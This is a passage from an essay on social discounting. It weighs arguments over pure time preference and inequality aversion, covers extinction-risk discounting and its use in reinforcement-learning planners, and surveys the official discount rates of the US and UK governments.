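At Arrow's own values, δ = 1% and η = 1.5, people would still have to save half their income, so a modest δ doesn't remove the heavy saving requirement that led Arrow to adopt it. Raising η to 3 and leaving δ near zero lowers the required saving more.

A better reason to use η is that saving 97% of income seems absurd largely because the people who would benefit will be much richer than the people who pay, and η is the parameter that accounts for differences in wealth. Raising either parameter favours the present when consumption is growing, but when consumption is shrinking, raising η favours later people while raising δ still favours the present. Suppose consumption falls by 1% a year. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the consumption discount rate is −2%, so an extra unit counts for more if it goes to the poorer people who come later. With δ = 3% and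 η = 1, the rate is +2%, so an extra unit counts for less if it goes to them, even though they are poorer. Raising δ to avoid subsidising rich successors therefore also reduces the help given to poor ones.

The climate economist William Nordhaus gave a more vivid example of what a near-zero δ can imply. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. With the parameters of Stern's review, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, Nordhaus calculates that the world should be willing to pay 15% of a year's consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. (With a constant population, those two parameters alone give about 8%, which is still an enormous sum for so small a harm.)

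The result depends as much on η as on the near-zero discounting that Nordhaus blames. When η = 1, losing 0.01% of consumption reduces a generation's welfare by the same amount however rich it is. With δ at 0.1%, all the years after 2200 together then count as much as about 820 years at today's weight. Raising δ to 1.5% cuts this to under 4 years. Raising η to 2 instead cuts it to about 5, if consumption grows by 1.3% a year, the forecast in Stern's review. A reader who finds the $7 trillion bill absurd has a reason to change one of the parameters, but can't tell from the example alone which one.

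A high η also supports large transfers from richer to poorer people alive today. Dasgupta compares a person who consumes $360 a year with one who consumes $36,000. At η = 2, a 1% cut for the poorer person is as bad as a 50% cut for the richer one, and at η = 3 it is as bad as a 93% cut. Stern and a colleague, Chris Taylor, made a similar point against Nordhaus. At η = 3, taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of the resources would be worthwhile even if more than 99% of it were lost on the way, and they asked whether Nordhaus favoured redistribution on that scale. Dasgupta answers that such cases are a poor test of η because our reactions to them also reflect worries about incentives. He suggests values of 2 to 3, or perhaps higher.

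Beard and Kaczmarek object to building any concern for fairness into η. They regard η as a factual measure of how much well-being extra consumption brings, and would adjust δ for expected growth instead. But δ would then be negative if later people were expected to be poorer. It would weight people's welfare by how well off they are, even though it is called a rate of time preference.

Another reply is to leave δ at zero and limit how much anyone has to sacrifice. People already think this way about distance. A well-off person could do far more good by giving most of their income to people in extreme poverty abroad, but most of us don't believe that morality requires it. We explain this by saying that people are entitled to keep something for themselves, not that suffering matters less the farther away it is.

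Arrow ended up close to this view. In the last part of the lecture, Arrow draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and suggests that each generation may give extra weight to its own welfare while treating all later generations alike. In the reservoir example, if the first generation gives every later one a weight of β, draining is worth 10 + 8β and sharing is worth 5 + 14β, so the first generation may drain the reservoir if β is below about 0.83. But Arrow's suggestion does not allow it to give the second generation more weight than the third, as a constant positive δ would require.

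Each later generation will favour itself in turn, so the first has to expect the second to spend part of whatever it inherits. Arrow notes that the resulting saving looks much as it would under some constant discount rate, although no generation discounts that way. Dasgupta doubts that the view applies to public policy, because a private person may favour their own projects but an official who decides for everybody has less excuse. That seems right when officials would be favouring their own interests, but it leaves open whether they may protect the present generation from a ruinous sacrifice.

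### Do people's own choices settle the rate?

Nordhaus also argues that climate policy should be consistent with returns in the real economy. Suppose a climate project returns 2% a year and ordinary investment returns 4%. Over a century, each unit put into the project grows to about 7, while a unit invested elsewhere grows to about 50. A planner who cared about later people as much as present ones should choose the ordinary investment and pass on the proceeds. Nordhaus therefore recommends that the world invest first in ordinary capital, education and research, and tighten its climate policy as it gets richer.

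This is a strong argument about r and the return on alternative investments, but it applies equally when δ = 0, so it doesn't support a positive δ. It also depends on somebody making the better investment and passing the proceeds on to later people. Arrow observes that governments pay for public projects mainly with taxes that fall more on consumption than on investment. If the alternative to a sea wall is that households spend slightly more for a century, no fund grows at 4% for the people the wall would have protected. Dasgupta adds that private returns leave out damage to the climate, so energy-intensive activities may be profitable for their owners even when their return to society is negative.

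Nordhaus also wants the parameters to match what people do. In a growth model, the return on capital should equal δ + ηg, and both the return and g are observable. Dasgupta gives Nordhaus's earlier choice as δ = 3% and η = 1, which with growth of 1.3% yields 4.3%. But this is one equation with two unknowns. A δ of 1.7% with η = 2 also yields 4.3%, and so does a δ of zero with η of about 3.3. The market figures are therefore compatible with complete impartiality between generations if people are averse enough to inequality. Nordhaus acknowledges that a high η implies a low or even negative δ.

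It is also unclear which return to use. Arrow reports that short-term US Treasury bills, about the safest investment available, earned an average of 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. With growth of 1.3% and η = 1, that return would make δ slightly negative.

Even if other evidence settled η and δ turned out to be 2%, a planner would not necessarily have to adopt it. Someone who borrows to pay for a holiday and has less to spend next year bears the consequences of their own impatience, but when one generation drains a reservoir, the consequences fall on other people. Chichilnisky and colleagues see no reason why a person's impatience about their own life should affect how much other people count. The standard formula does not capture this difference because, as Dasgupta points out, it treats one person at two dates in the same way as two different people. Saving behaviour might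 reflect how people spread consumption over their own lives and reveal little about what they think they owe their descendants.

The best defence of Nordhaus's approach is the democratic argument that if most citizens discount the future, economists and philosophers have no right to overrule them. Dasgupta takes this argument seriously, warns against issuing ethical instructions like a philosopher-king, and proposes testing policies under several values of δ. Dasgupta also criticises Stern for taking η from consumer behaviour but δ from moral philosophers. Mixing sources in this way is hard to defend, even if both numbers are reasonable.

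But market returns reflect the preferences of people with a lot to invest far more than those of people with nothing, and they don't reflect the preferences of people who aren't born yet. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that researchers could at least ask the living population how it wants to treat later generations. Instead, they choose the discount rate themselves. Even if they did ask, a sincere majority would have interests that conflict with those of later generations, who can't take part in the decision. Pigou thought the state should to some degree protect the future against living people's preference for themselves.

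### Partiality towards our own descendants

Neither the demand for sacrifice nor the return on capital gives much reason to think that a person's welfare matters less because it comes later. Kinship is a more direct challenge to δ = 0. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2022) points out a gap in the case for equal weight, which is that a man may care more about his wife than about strangers without believing that strangers have a lower moral status. His reason is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his relationship to her and isn't a reason for everyone else. So even if a later life is worth exactly as much as an earlier one impartially, people alive now may have agent-relative reasons to care more about the earlier one. Stern, whose words Mogensen borrows for the title, thought this argument from kinship was the only ethical argument for a positive δ with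 any traction.

The next generation are our children, nieces and nephews. The one after that are our grandchildren, and the relationship weakens with each generation. If people may favour close relatives over distant ones, they may give each generation less weight than the one before. Relatives here include anyone whose family relationship to us we treat as important, whether or not it is biological.

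To see what discount rate this produces, suppose that generations are 30 years apart and that we owe every person a basic concern of 1. We add 4 for our children, 2 for our grandchildren, 1 for our great-grandchildren, and so on, halving the addition with each generation.

| Generation | Total weight | Yearly rate of decline to the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 5 | 1.7% |
| Grandchildren | 3 | 1.4% |
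| Great-grandchildren | 2 | 1.0% |
| Next | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| Next | 1.25 | 0.4% |

The rate is positive but falls towards zero, because only the extra concern fades. Parfit had used this point to argue that family ties can't justify a standard, constant rate, since even our most distant descendants shouldn't count for less than complete strangers do now. At a constant rate of 1.7%, they would count for less than those strangers within a century of our children's generation.

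Mogensen accepts this and works out how tight the limit is. At a constant 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of a person today. To defend that weight, we would have to care more about one of ourselves than about 1,710 strangers alive now, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. Mogensen suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500, which a constant 1.5% would reach after about 417 years. Even at 1/500, a trillion future people count for as much as two billion people today, so Mogensen concedes that kinship doesn't solve the problem of extreme sacrifice.

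A declining rate produces the same kind of reversal as the gym member's discounting, which raises the question of whether it can be rational. In Ramsey's example, people in 1928 use a higher rate for the first fifty years only, so people alive in 2000 disagree with them about how to weigh 2000 against 2050. Mogensen replies that these are different people with different children, and that two groups can disagree without either being irrational. This is a fair reply for human generations, although they can still undo each other's plans.

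Parfit's other objection was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child. The example shows that kinship can matter to decisions about harm. It doesn't show that parents may poison a stranger's well to make their children slightly richer, and some long-term policies look more like the well than the trolley. (Mogensen adds that large policies change who is born, so people centuries from now may owe their existence to a policy that seems to harm them.)

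A further difficulty is that most later people won't be descended from any given family or country. Consider a rich country choosing between helping poor people abroad today and protecting poor people abroad a century from now. Both groups are strangers to most of its citizens, so kinship gives them no reason to discount the second group. Mogensen tries to avoid this problem by asking what everyone now alive has reason to do together. Suppose two mothers can jointly save exactly two of three drowning people: one mother's son, the other's daughter, and a stranger. Neither mother on her own has reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they clearly have most reason to save the two children. Mogensen argues that the whole present generation may likewise favour the whole next one, since everyone in the next generation will be somebody's child.

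Mogensen's argument concerns internationally coordinated decisions, such as those on climate change or risks from AI. An AI system that serves humanity as a whole has no descendants, so it could make the same argument only by borrowing the partiality of its principals, the people whose interests it serves. If its principals are everyone alive today, a declining δ is as defensible for the system as it is for them. They wouldn't be obliged to choose a declining δ, because Mogensen thinks that morality permits far more of this partiality than it requires. But if "humanity" includes later people, the argument fails. People in 2200 will be more closely related to people in 2230 than to us, and their partiality will favour their own time, so a system that serves both groups couldn't derive a common δ from a single family tie.

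A long-running system would also face the consistency problem that Mogensen's answer avoids for human beings. That answer depends on one set of decision-makers replacing another, but a system that ran for two centuries could be the same planner throughout. If it kept the priorities of the generation that launched it, it would still favour that generation's grandchildren over later people long after that generation had died. If it instead adopted the priorities of whoever was alive, it would predictably abandon its own plans.

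Beard and Kaczmarek give a reason for favouring the present that an AI system could use more easily, because it doesn't involve family. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, connected by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Miners in A can get help only from others in A, while miners in B can get help from both shafts. If everyone in A divided their concern equally, miners in B would receive more help overall, so people in A should give priority to A. Similarly, people alive now can get help only from each other, while later people can get help from us and from each other.

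This argument depends on who can help, which is only loosely connected to when people live. It is persuasive for problems that later people will be able to fix themselves, perhaps with more money and better technology, but it fails for losses they can't reverse. If the first generation drains the reservoir and there is no other source of water, people in the third generation can't help each other. Only earlier people could have left them water, so by Beard and Kaczmarek's own reasoning, the third generation has a stronger claim on those earlier people.

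## Can discounting stand for the risk that later people never exist?

Most people who think that later lives matter as much as earlier ones still accept discounting them for the risk that they never exist. If a war or an asteroid ends civilisation in 2100, a sacrifice made today for people in 2150 does no good. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year is based entirely on this risk. Researchers in reinforcement learning often interpret γ in a similar way, as the chance that the process continues for another step.

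Both readings lead to the same formula. Suppose that each year the process has a chance h of ending, and that reward stops when it ends. The reward in year t arrives only if the process survives that long, which has a probability of (1 − h)ᵗ. So

expected total = R₀ + (1 − h)R₁ + (1 − h)²R₂ + …

= R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ = 1 − h.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the continuous-time version, γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate. A fixed discount factor matches the risk only if the hazard is constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that only a constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the chance of lasting another century is the same however long the process has already lasted.

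If a discount rate stands for the risk that later people never exist, it is a forecast and can be wrong. A rate of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction within the next century, while 1.5% implies a 78% chance. Anyone who defends 1.5% as an allowance for extinction but doesn't believe that forecast must be discounting later people for some other reason.

### Fairness towards people who may never exist

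Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) argue in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* that weighting people by their chance of existing treats them fairly. They start from a thought experiment by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which someone chooses a policy without knowing whose life they will lead, and has an equal chance of leading each one. For a finite population, the best choice is the policy with the highest average welfare, which counts everybody equally.

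With endless generations, no such lottery exists. If infinitely many people each had the same positive chance, the chances would add up to infinity, and if each had a chance of zero, they would add up to zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore make the chances equal on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence. The chance of being any particular member of generation t is then proportional to σₜ, the probability that humanity survives until then, and the policy to choose is the one that maximises

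σ₀W₀ + σ₁W₁ + σ₂W₂ + …,

where Wₜ is the total welfare of generation t. In the reservoir example, a hazard of 0.1% a year gives the third generation a weight of about 94%, because that is its chance of existing. If it does exist, its welfare counts in full.

The argument requires that welfare have an upper and a lower limit, that never existing count as zero, and that the expected number of people who will ever live be finite. The last condition would fail if the hazard were 0.1% a year and the population grew by 0.2% a year for as long as it survived. Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that human action has a negligible effect on the hazard. Their examples of such risks are the gradual brightening of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts.

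The expected number of future people can be infinite even without population growth if the hazard is unknown. Fedus and colleagues use Sozou's 1998 result that if the hazard is constant but unknown, and beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is about 9%, compared with about 0.005% if the hazard is known to be 0.2%. The difference comes from the possibility that the true hazard is very low. Unless the planner can rule out hazards close to zero, the chance of surviving to each later year falls so slowly that the sum of these chances is infinite, and so is the expected number of people.

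The formula 1/(1 + kt) is also the hyperbolic rule that the gym member used. The gym member abandoned a plan because they restarted the curve at each decision, but a planner who discounts for an unknown hazard doesn't have to do that. Five hundred years of survival are evidence that the hazard is low, so the chance of lasting another 500 years rises from 50% to 67%. If the planner updates in this way, the relative weights of the remaining years stay as they were at the start.

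Fedus and colleagues tested the formula in a simple simulated world where an agent picks one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, and each run has its own hidden hazard. Hyperbolic discounting with the correct k predicted the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. The lowest error with a single γ was 0.566. A single γ of 0.975 still led to the best path, but it would have been unreliable for choosing among the others if that path had been closed.

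### Counting the end twice

Fedus and colleagues also show that each policy has the same value whether the agent discounts by γ in a world that never ends or doesn't discount in a world that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. Designers can use either approach, but they shouldn't combine them.

Suppose a planning system's model of the world already includes a 0.2% chance each year that civilisation ends, so civilisation's expected span is 1/0.002 = 500 years. If the designers also set the discount factor γ to 0.998 a year to allow for extinction, they count the risk twice and unintentionally give the system a pure time preference of about 0.2% a year. The weight on year t becomes 0.998ᵗ × 0.998ᵗ, and the weights add up to only about 250 years. People 500 years from now get 14% of full weight, although their chance of existing is 37%.

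This mistake may be hard to spot, because a model can include the end of the process even if no variable in it represents the end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a weighted mixture of computable models of its environment. In some of these models, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, and prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. To find out whether a model includes the end in this way, designers would have to check whether its probabilities for the next step add up to 1.

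Leaving the hazard out of both places is also a mistake, and a system that learns from experience could easily make it. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk on its current course tends to zero, whatever the true risk. A planner that estimated the risk of human extinction from historical records would face a similar problem, because no record includes a human extinction. Including even a rough explicit figure for the risk in γ would be better than leaving it out.

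### Risks that the plan can change

A fixed γ gives an agent no credit for making survival more likely. Suppose that each year of civilisation is worth 1 unit of welfare, the risk that civilisation ends is 0.2% a year, and a safety programme would permanently halve that risk to 0.1%. The programme would double the expected future from 500 years to 1,000, so it would be worth giving up almost half of each year's welfare for ever to have it. But a planner that represents the risk only by γ = 0.998 adds up the same yearly welfare with the same weights and gets 500 with or without the programme, so it rejects the programme if it requires giving up any welfare at all.

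Updating γ to 0.999 afterwards would correct later plans, but it wouldn't give the planner a reason to start the programme. Adding the hazard to the world model while leaving γ at 0.998 isn't enough either. The planner would then calculate that the programme lengthens the future from 250 years to about 334, a gain of 83 years instead of 500.

A better method is to replace γ with 1 − h(s, a), a survival chance that depends on what the agent does. Pitis's axioms for rational agents allow this. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) sets out an objective of this kind for intensive care. The patient's chance of dying in the next time step depends on their condition and the treatment, and the aim is to maximise the probability that they survive their stay. If the survival chance were fixed, the objective would not penalise a treatment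 for raising the risk of death.

Once actions affect how long the process lasts, the zero point of the reward matters too. With a fixed γ and no end date, adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every plan equally, so it changes no decision. With a variable hazard, adding a constant changes the value of longer-lasting plans more. In the safety example, subtracting 2 from each year's welfare turns the totals of 500 and 1,000 into −500 and −1,000, so the planner prefers the more dangerous world. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. Designers therefore have to decide how good a year must be to count as better than no year.

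### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. In their model, humanity faces a constant extinction risk M each period, and each person also faces a constant risk m of dying individually. A selfish person discounts by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event ends their consumption. Someone who cares about their whole family line discounts by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births replace deaths, this equals 1 − M. With M = 0.1% and m = 1% a year, the selfish person's discount rate is about 1.1%, and the rate for someone who cares about their family line is 0.1%.

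So having children offsets individual mortality but not extinction. If people believe that M is higher, their discount rate rises and they invest less in the distant future. Growiec and Prettner conclude that they will also invest less in preventing extinction, and suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics and reducing risks from AI.

The first part of the argument is sound, because people who think that civilisation may not last have less reason to build a dam whose benefits are spread over 200 years. But M is fixed in the model, so nobody in it can choose to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a measure would lower the risk. That exception covers almost all prevention, since people have little reason to pay for a safety measure unless they expect it to work.

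Adding a choice to reduce M shows how much of the paradox remains. If each year is worth 1 unit and there is no other discounting, the expected value of the future is 1/M. The gain from prevention, in years of welfare, is as follows.

| Effect of prevention | Gain if M is 0.1% a year | Gain if M is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points for one year | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Halves the risk for one year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
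| Halves the risk permanently | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lowers the risk permanently to 0.05% | 1,000 | 1,900 |

A version of the paradox holds in the first and third rows, because surviving this year is worth less if people will probably die out soon anyway. In the last row the incentive grows with the danger, because the measure removes nearly all of the risk and opens up a long future. The effect depends on whether the danger is permanent or something humanity can get past, and a model with one constant M can't represent that difference.

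The effect is also much smaller if people have other reasons to discount the future. Growiec and Prettner put the usual discount rate in macroeconomic models at about 5% a year. If people already discount at that rate, raising M from 0.1% to 1% shortens the future they care about from roughly 20 years to 17, rather than from 1,000 to 100.

In the model, people act on the risk they believe exists, and Growiec and Prettner think that politicians now behave as if this risk, M, were close to zero. Someone who believes the risk is zero has no reason to spend money on prevention, so acknowledging a real risk can only strengthen their incentive to reduce it.

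### Choosing the end date

*Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2026) lets a planner choose both what each generation consumes and how many generations there will be. It uses critical-level utilitarianism, under which an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above a set threshold. A generation that consumes c contributes log c, with units chosen so that c = 1 is the threshold. People in a generation just below the threshold may have lives that are good for them, but the planner still counts those lives as a loss.

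The simplest case has no discounting and a stock of 150 units that never grows. If n generations share it equally, the total is n × log(150/n). One generation would give a total of 5, and 150 generations would give 0, because each would have one unit and be exactly at the threshold. The total is highest, at 55.2, with 150/e (about 55) generations receiving 2.7 units each. Nakano and Nishimura call such an ending "altruistic termination". A later planner with the same objective would choose the same end date, because the first planner could already have chosen any better continuation.

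If the economy is productive enough, the best plan has no end. A very small change in the economy's parameters can determine whether the plan ends. In one pair of undiscounted examples, output is 1.05 × k^θ, where k is capital and θ measures how slowly its returns diminish. With θ = 0.991 the best plan ends at generation 117, and with θ = 0.992 it never ends. No economist could estimate θ that precisely, so acting on the result would be reckless.

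The threshold matters just as much. In the simple case, halving it doubles the best number of generations to about 110. The model also fixes the size of each generation. If each could be half as large, the same stock would support the same number of people at the same standard of living for twice as long, and the objective's total would not change. Then the objective limits how many people should live but gives no reason for them to die out early.

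A survival probability can't represent an end that the planner causes. If the designers of such a system described its end date as an allowance for extinction risk, they would be presenting a decision about who should exist as if it were a forecast.

### Which risks belong in γ?

Discounting for extinction is legitimate when the annual risk is roughly constant, isn't counted elsewhere in the calculation, and doesn't depend on which plan the agent chooses. The last condition allows only a very small rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. At a natural extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 10^−130, and even at 0.001% it would be only 5%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because only survivors can observe such a record, but it suggests that natural hazards account for very little of Stern's 0.1%. The rest would have to come mostly from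 human activities such as war and the development of dangerous technologies, and a long-term plan may be able to change those risks. They belong in the model of the world, so that the planner takes into account the benefit of reducing them.

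## What rates do experts, governments and AI policy models use?

Official discount rates usually start between 2% and 7% a year, many times higher than the risk of extinction could plausibly justify. Most of the rate reflects expected growth in incomes or the interest that money could earn elsewhere. Economists who study discounting most often give zero as the rate of pure time preference.

### What economists recommend

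The best evidence on economists' views comes from Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*. They searched leading economics journals and found 627 authors who had written about social discounting since 2000. In 2014, 197 of these authors gave usable answers to their survey, and 185 of those gave numbers. They asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations, and to give worldwide averages for a period of more than 100 years. Separate questions covered each part of the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, and the overall rate the organisation should use.

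For pure time preference (δ), the most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. About 38% of respondents chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%, but answers ranged up to 8%, and the high ones pull up the mean. Welfare a century away keeps 61% of its weight at the median rate and 33% at the mean rate. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm it.

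Respondents agreed more on the overall rate. The median was 2% and the mean 2.27%. Answers ran from 0 to 10%, but more than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable. In a survey that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 2001, answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%.

Most of these economists did not follow the Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each respondent's own δ, η and g into it, the average result was about 3.5%, which is 1.2 percentage points higher than the average rate they recommended. One reason is uncertainty about growth. If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², a more complete version of the formula subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ². With η = 2 and a standard deviation of 4%, that lowers the rate by about half a percentage point. Uncertainty lowers the rate because an extra unit of goods does the most good in futures where people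 turn out to be poor. Another reason is that natural goods such as clean water may become scarcer while manufactured goods become more plentiful, so the value of natural goods rises over time. Respondents who raised this point recommended rates almost a full percentage point lower than the others did.

An economist's overall rate is therefore a poor guide to that economist's δ. In the formula, raising δ by one percentage point raises the overall rate, r, by one point, but among the respondents, a δ one point higher went with an overall rate only about a third of a point higher.

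Even the answers about δ don't all measure the same thing. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) includes respondents' comments on their answers. One economist suggested 0.2% as an allowance for catastrophe. Another chose 1% mainly as a crude way of giving less weight to very long-run forecasts, not because later welfare should count for less. Engineers plan with a low γ for much the same reason when their model of the world is rough. Other respondents defended a positive rate as such, for instance out of respect for people's own preferences. But the median of 0.5% probably overstates how much economists would discount a later person who was certain to exist and whose welfare they could predict.

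### What philosophers recommend

Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. Of the 46 they identified as having relevant expertise, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions received just 10 answers. Many of the philosophers were reluctant to reduce the problem to a few parameters. Some preferred rules that protect later people's rights, or that rule out certain kinds of environmental damage whatever the benefits.

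| Question | Economists, median (mean) | Philosophers, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% (1.1%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| Fall in the value of extra consumption, η | 1.0 (1.4) | 1.3 (1.4) |
| Growth in consumption per person, g | 1.6% (1.7%) | 1.5% (1.6%) |
| Overall discount rate | 2.0% (2.3%) | 2.4% (2.3%) |
| Weight on justice rather than market returns | 70% (62%) | 80% (79%) |

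Of the 14 philosophers who answered the question about δ, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The two groups look very similar on the overall rate, and all but one of the 11 philosophers who gave an acceptable range included 2% in it. Nesje and colleagues call this strong agreement. With 11 answers, though, their statistical test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the evidence for agreement is suggestive at best.

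They then used the answers in an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. The median values of δ and η were 0.075% and 1.25 among the ten philosophers who had given both, and 0.5% and 1 among the economists. For emissions in 2020, the model put the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide at $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. In both cases the best policy kept warming to about 1.4°C by 2100.

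The results are so close because the differences between the two groups' values cancel, but they do so only when growth is about 1.6%. At that rate, the philosophers' values imply a consumption discount rate of 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.6%, or 2.08%, and the economists' imply 2.1%. If consumption instead fell by 1% a year, the philosophers' rate would be about −1.2% and the economists' −0.5%, so the philosophers would do considerably more for later generations, who would be poorer.

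They also don't cancel when a system's reward is welfare itself, because the discount factor then depends only on δ, not on η or g. The reservoir planner described earlier shares the water if δ is below about 0.3% a year and drains it if δ is higher. It would therefore share the water at the philosophers' rate of 0.075% and drain it at the economists' 0.5%, even though the two groups agree almost to the dollar about carbon.

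A zero δ doesn't always lead to stricter climate policy, either. Three of the ten philosophers chose δ = 0 with η = 2, which implies harm of $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, about half the figure implied by the economists' medians. These philosophers count later people fully, but they are more reluctant to take from the present generation to benefit a richer one.

### The United States changes its rate twice

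US agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The 3% rate was based on the return that ordinary savers get on safe assets, and the 7% rate on the return to private capital.

On 9 November 2023, OMB replaced these with a single rate that starts at 2%. OMB's *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023) calculates the 2% from the average yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years, which was 1.7% after inflation, plus 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the new version dropped the 7% rate.

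OMB's 2% rate applied to effects up to 2079, then fell in small steps to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172. The rate fell because OMB treated future interest rates as uncertain, not because it assumed that later governments would be more patient. It simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates, calculated the discount factor for each date on each path, and averaged the factors.

Averaging over possible rates makes the equivalent constant rate fall as the horizon lengthens. If the true rate will be either 1% or 3% for ever, with equal probability, a benefit 100 years away keeps either 37% or 5.2% of its weight. The average is 21%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.6%. Over 200 years, the equivalent rate is 1.3%. It falls towards 1% because the 3% path contributes less and less to the average, as also happens with the higher rate when the hazard rate is unknown.

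The new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. It was revoked a few weeks later. Accounts differ on whether this happened in January or February 2025 because there were two steps. On 31 January, President Trump signed an executive order instructing the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the one of 17 September 2003, according to the Federal Register's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). The director did so in a memorandum that OMB lists under 12 February, which restored the 3% and 7% rates.

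*Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* (2025), by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental data, reports that experts believe the law requires peer review of such guidance. Nearly ten months after the order, no review had begun, and the Environmental Protection Agency's software for valuing cleaner air still used a 2% discount rate by default.

OMB's list of memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no further change to Circular A-4, but it does include new rates for a related document, Circular A-94. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) sets a rate of 2.0% after inflation for periods of 30 years or more. The memo covers decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and explicitly excludes regulation and the cost-benefit analysis of public investment. A US agency in 2026 may therefore discount at 2% when it compares leases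 and at 3% and 7% when it assesses a rule on emissions.

These differences have large effects over a century. A benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth $138 million today at 2%, $52 million at 3% and a little over $1 million at 7%. Nesje and colleagues recall that when the first Trump administration recalculated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, raising the rate from 3% to 7% reduced the estimate by a factor of seven. New York State lowered its rate from 3% to 2%, and its estimate rose from $40 to $125.

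### The British rate

The Green Book, the British government's guide to assessing public projects, uses a discount rate of 3.5%. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) sets out the rate as δ + μg + L, a version of the Ramsey formula with μ in place of η. Pure time preference (δ) is 0.5%, μ is 1, growth (g) is 2%, and L, an allowance for catastrophic risks, is 1%.

If L, at 1% a year, measured only the risk of human extinction, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The figure makes sense only if it also covers events that would wipe out a project's benefits without ending civilisation. An AI planner that used 1% as its hazard rate would therefore assign far too low a probability to later people existing.

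The British rate also declines. HM Treasury sets it at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, it has limited discounting calculations to 125 years. A benefit in year 125 still has about 2.7% of the weight it would have today, but a benefit in year 126 isn't counted, however many people it would reach.

The British Treasury's discount rates depend on the length of the delay, whereas the rates the American OMB issued in 2023 were attached to calendar years. An analyst using the OMB schedule in 2040 would therefore have compared 2100 with 2101 exactly as an analyst in 2024 did. Under the Treasury's schedule, the comparison can change as time passes. Suppose a project can deliver a benefit of 100 in year 40 or 103.2 in year 41. Today the rate between those years is 3.0%, so waiting is worthwhile. Twenty years from now they will be years 20 and 21,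 the rate between them will be 3.5%, and the Treasury's method will favour taking the 100. This is the same reversal that made the gym member abandon the plan to exercise, and an automated planner that recalculated every year with the British schedule would be prone to it.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* of February 2026 kept the short-term rate at 3.5%, but the Treasury also commissioned an independent review of the discount rate from Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who had worked on both expert surveys. The technical annexes in their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) are dated 30 June 2026, and the Treasury has published a response.

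### From an official rate to a discount factor

The table converts these rates into the yearly factor that an engineer would use, and shows how much weight is left after a century.

| Source of the rate | What it discounts | Yearly rate | Yearly factor | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' median δ | Welfare | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Economists' median δ | Welfare | 0.5% | 0.995 | 61% |
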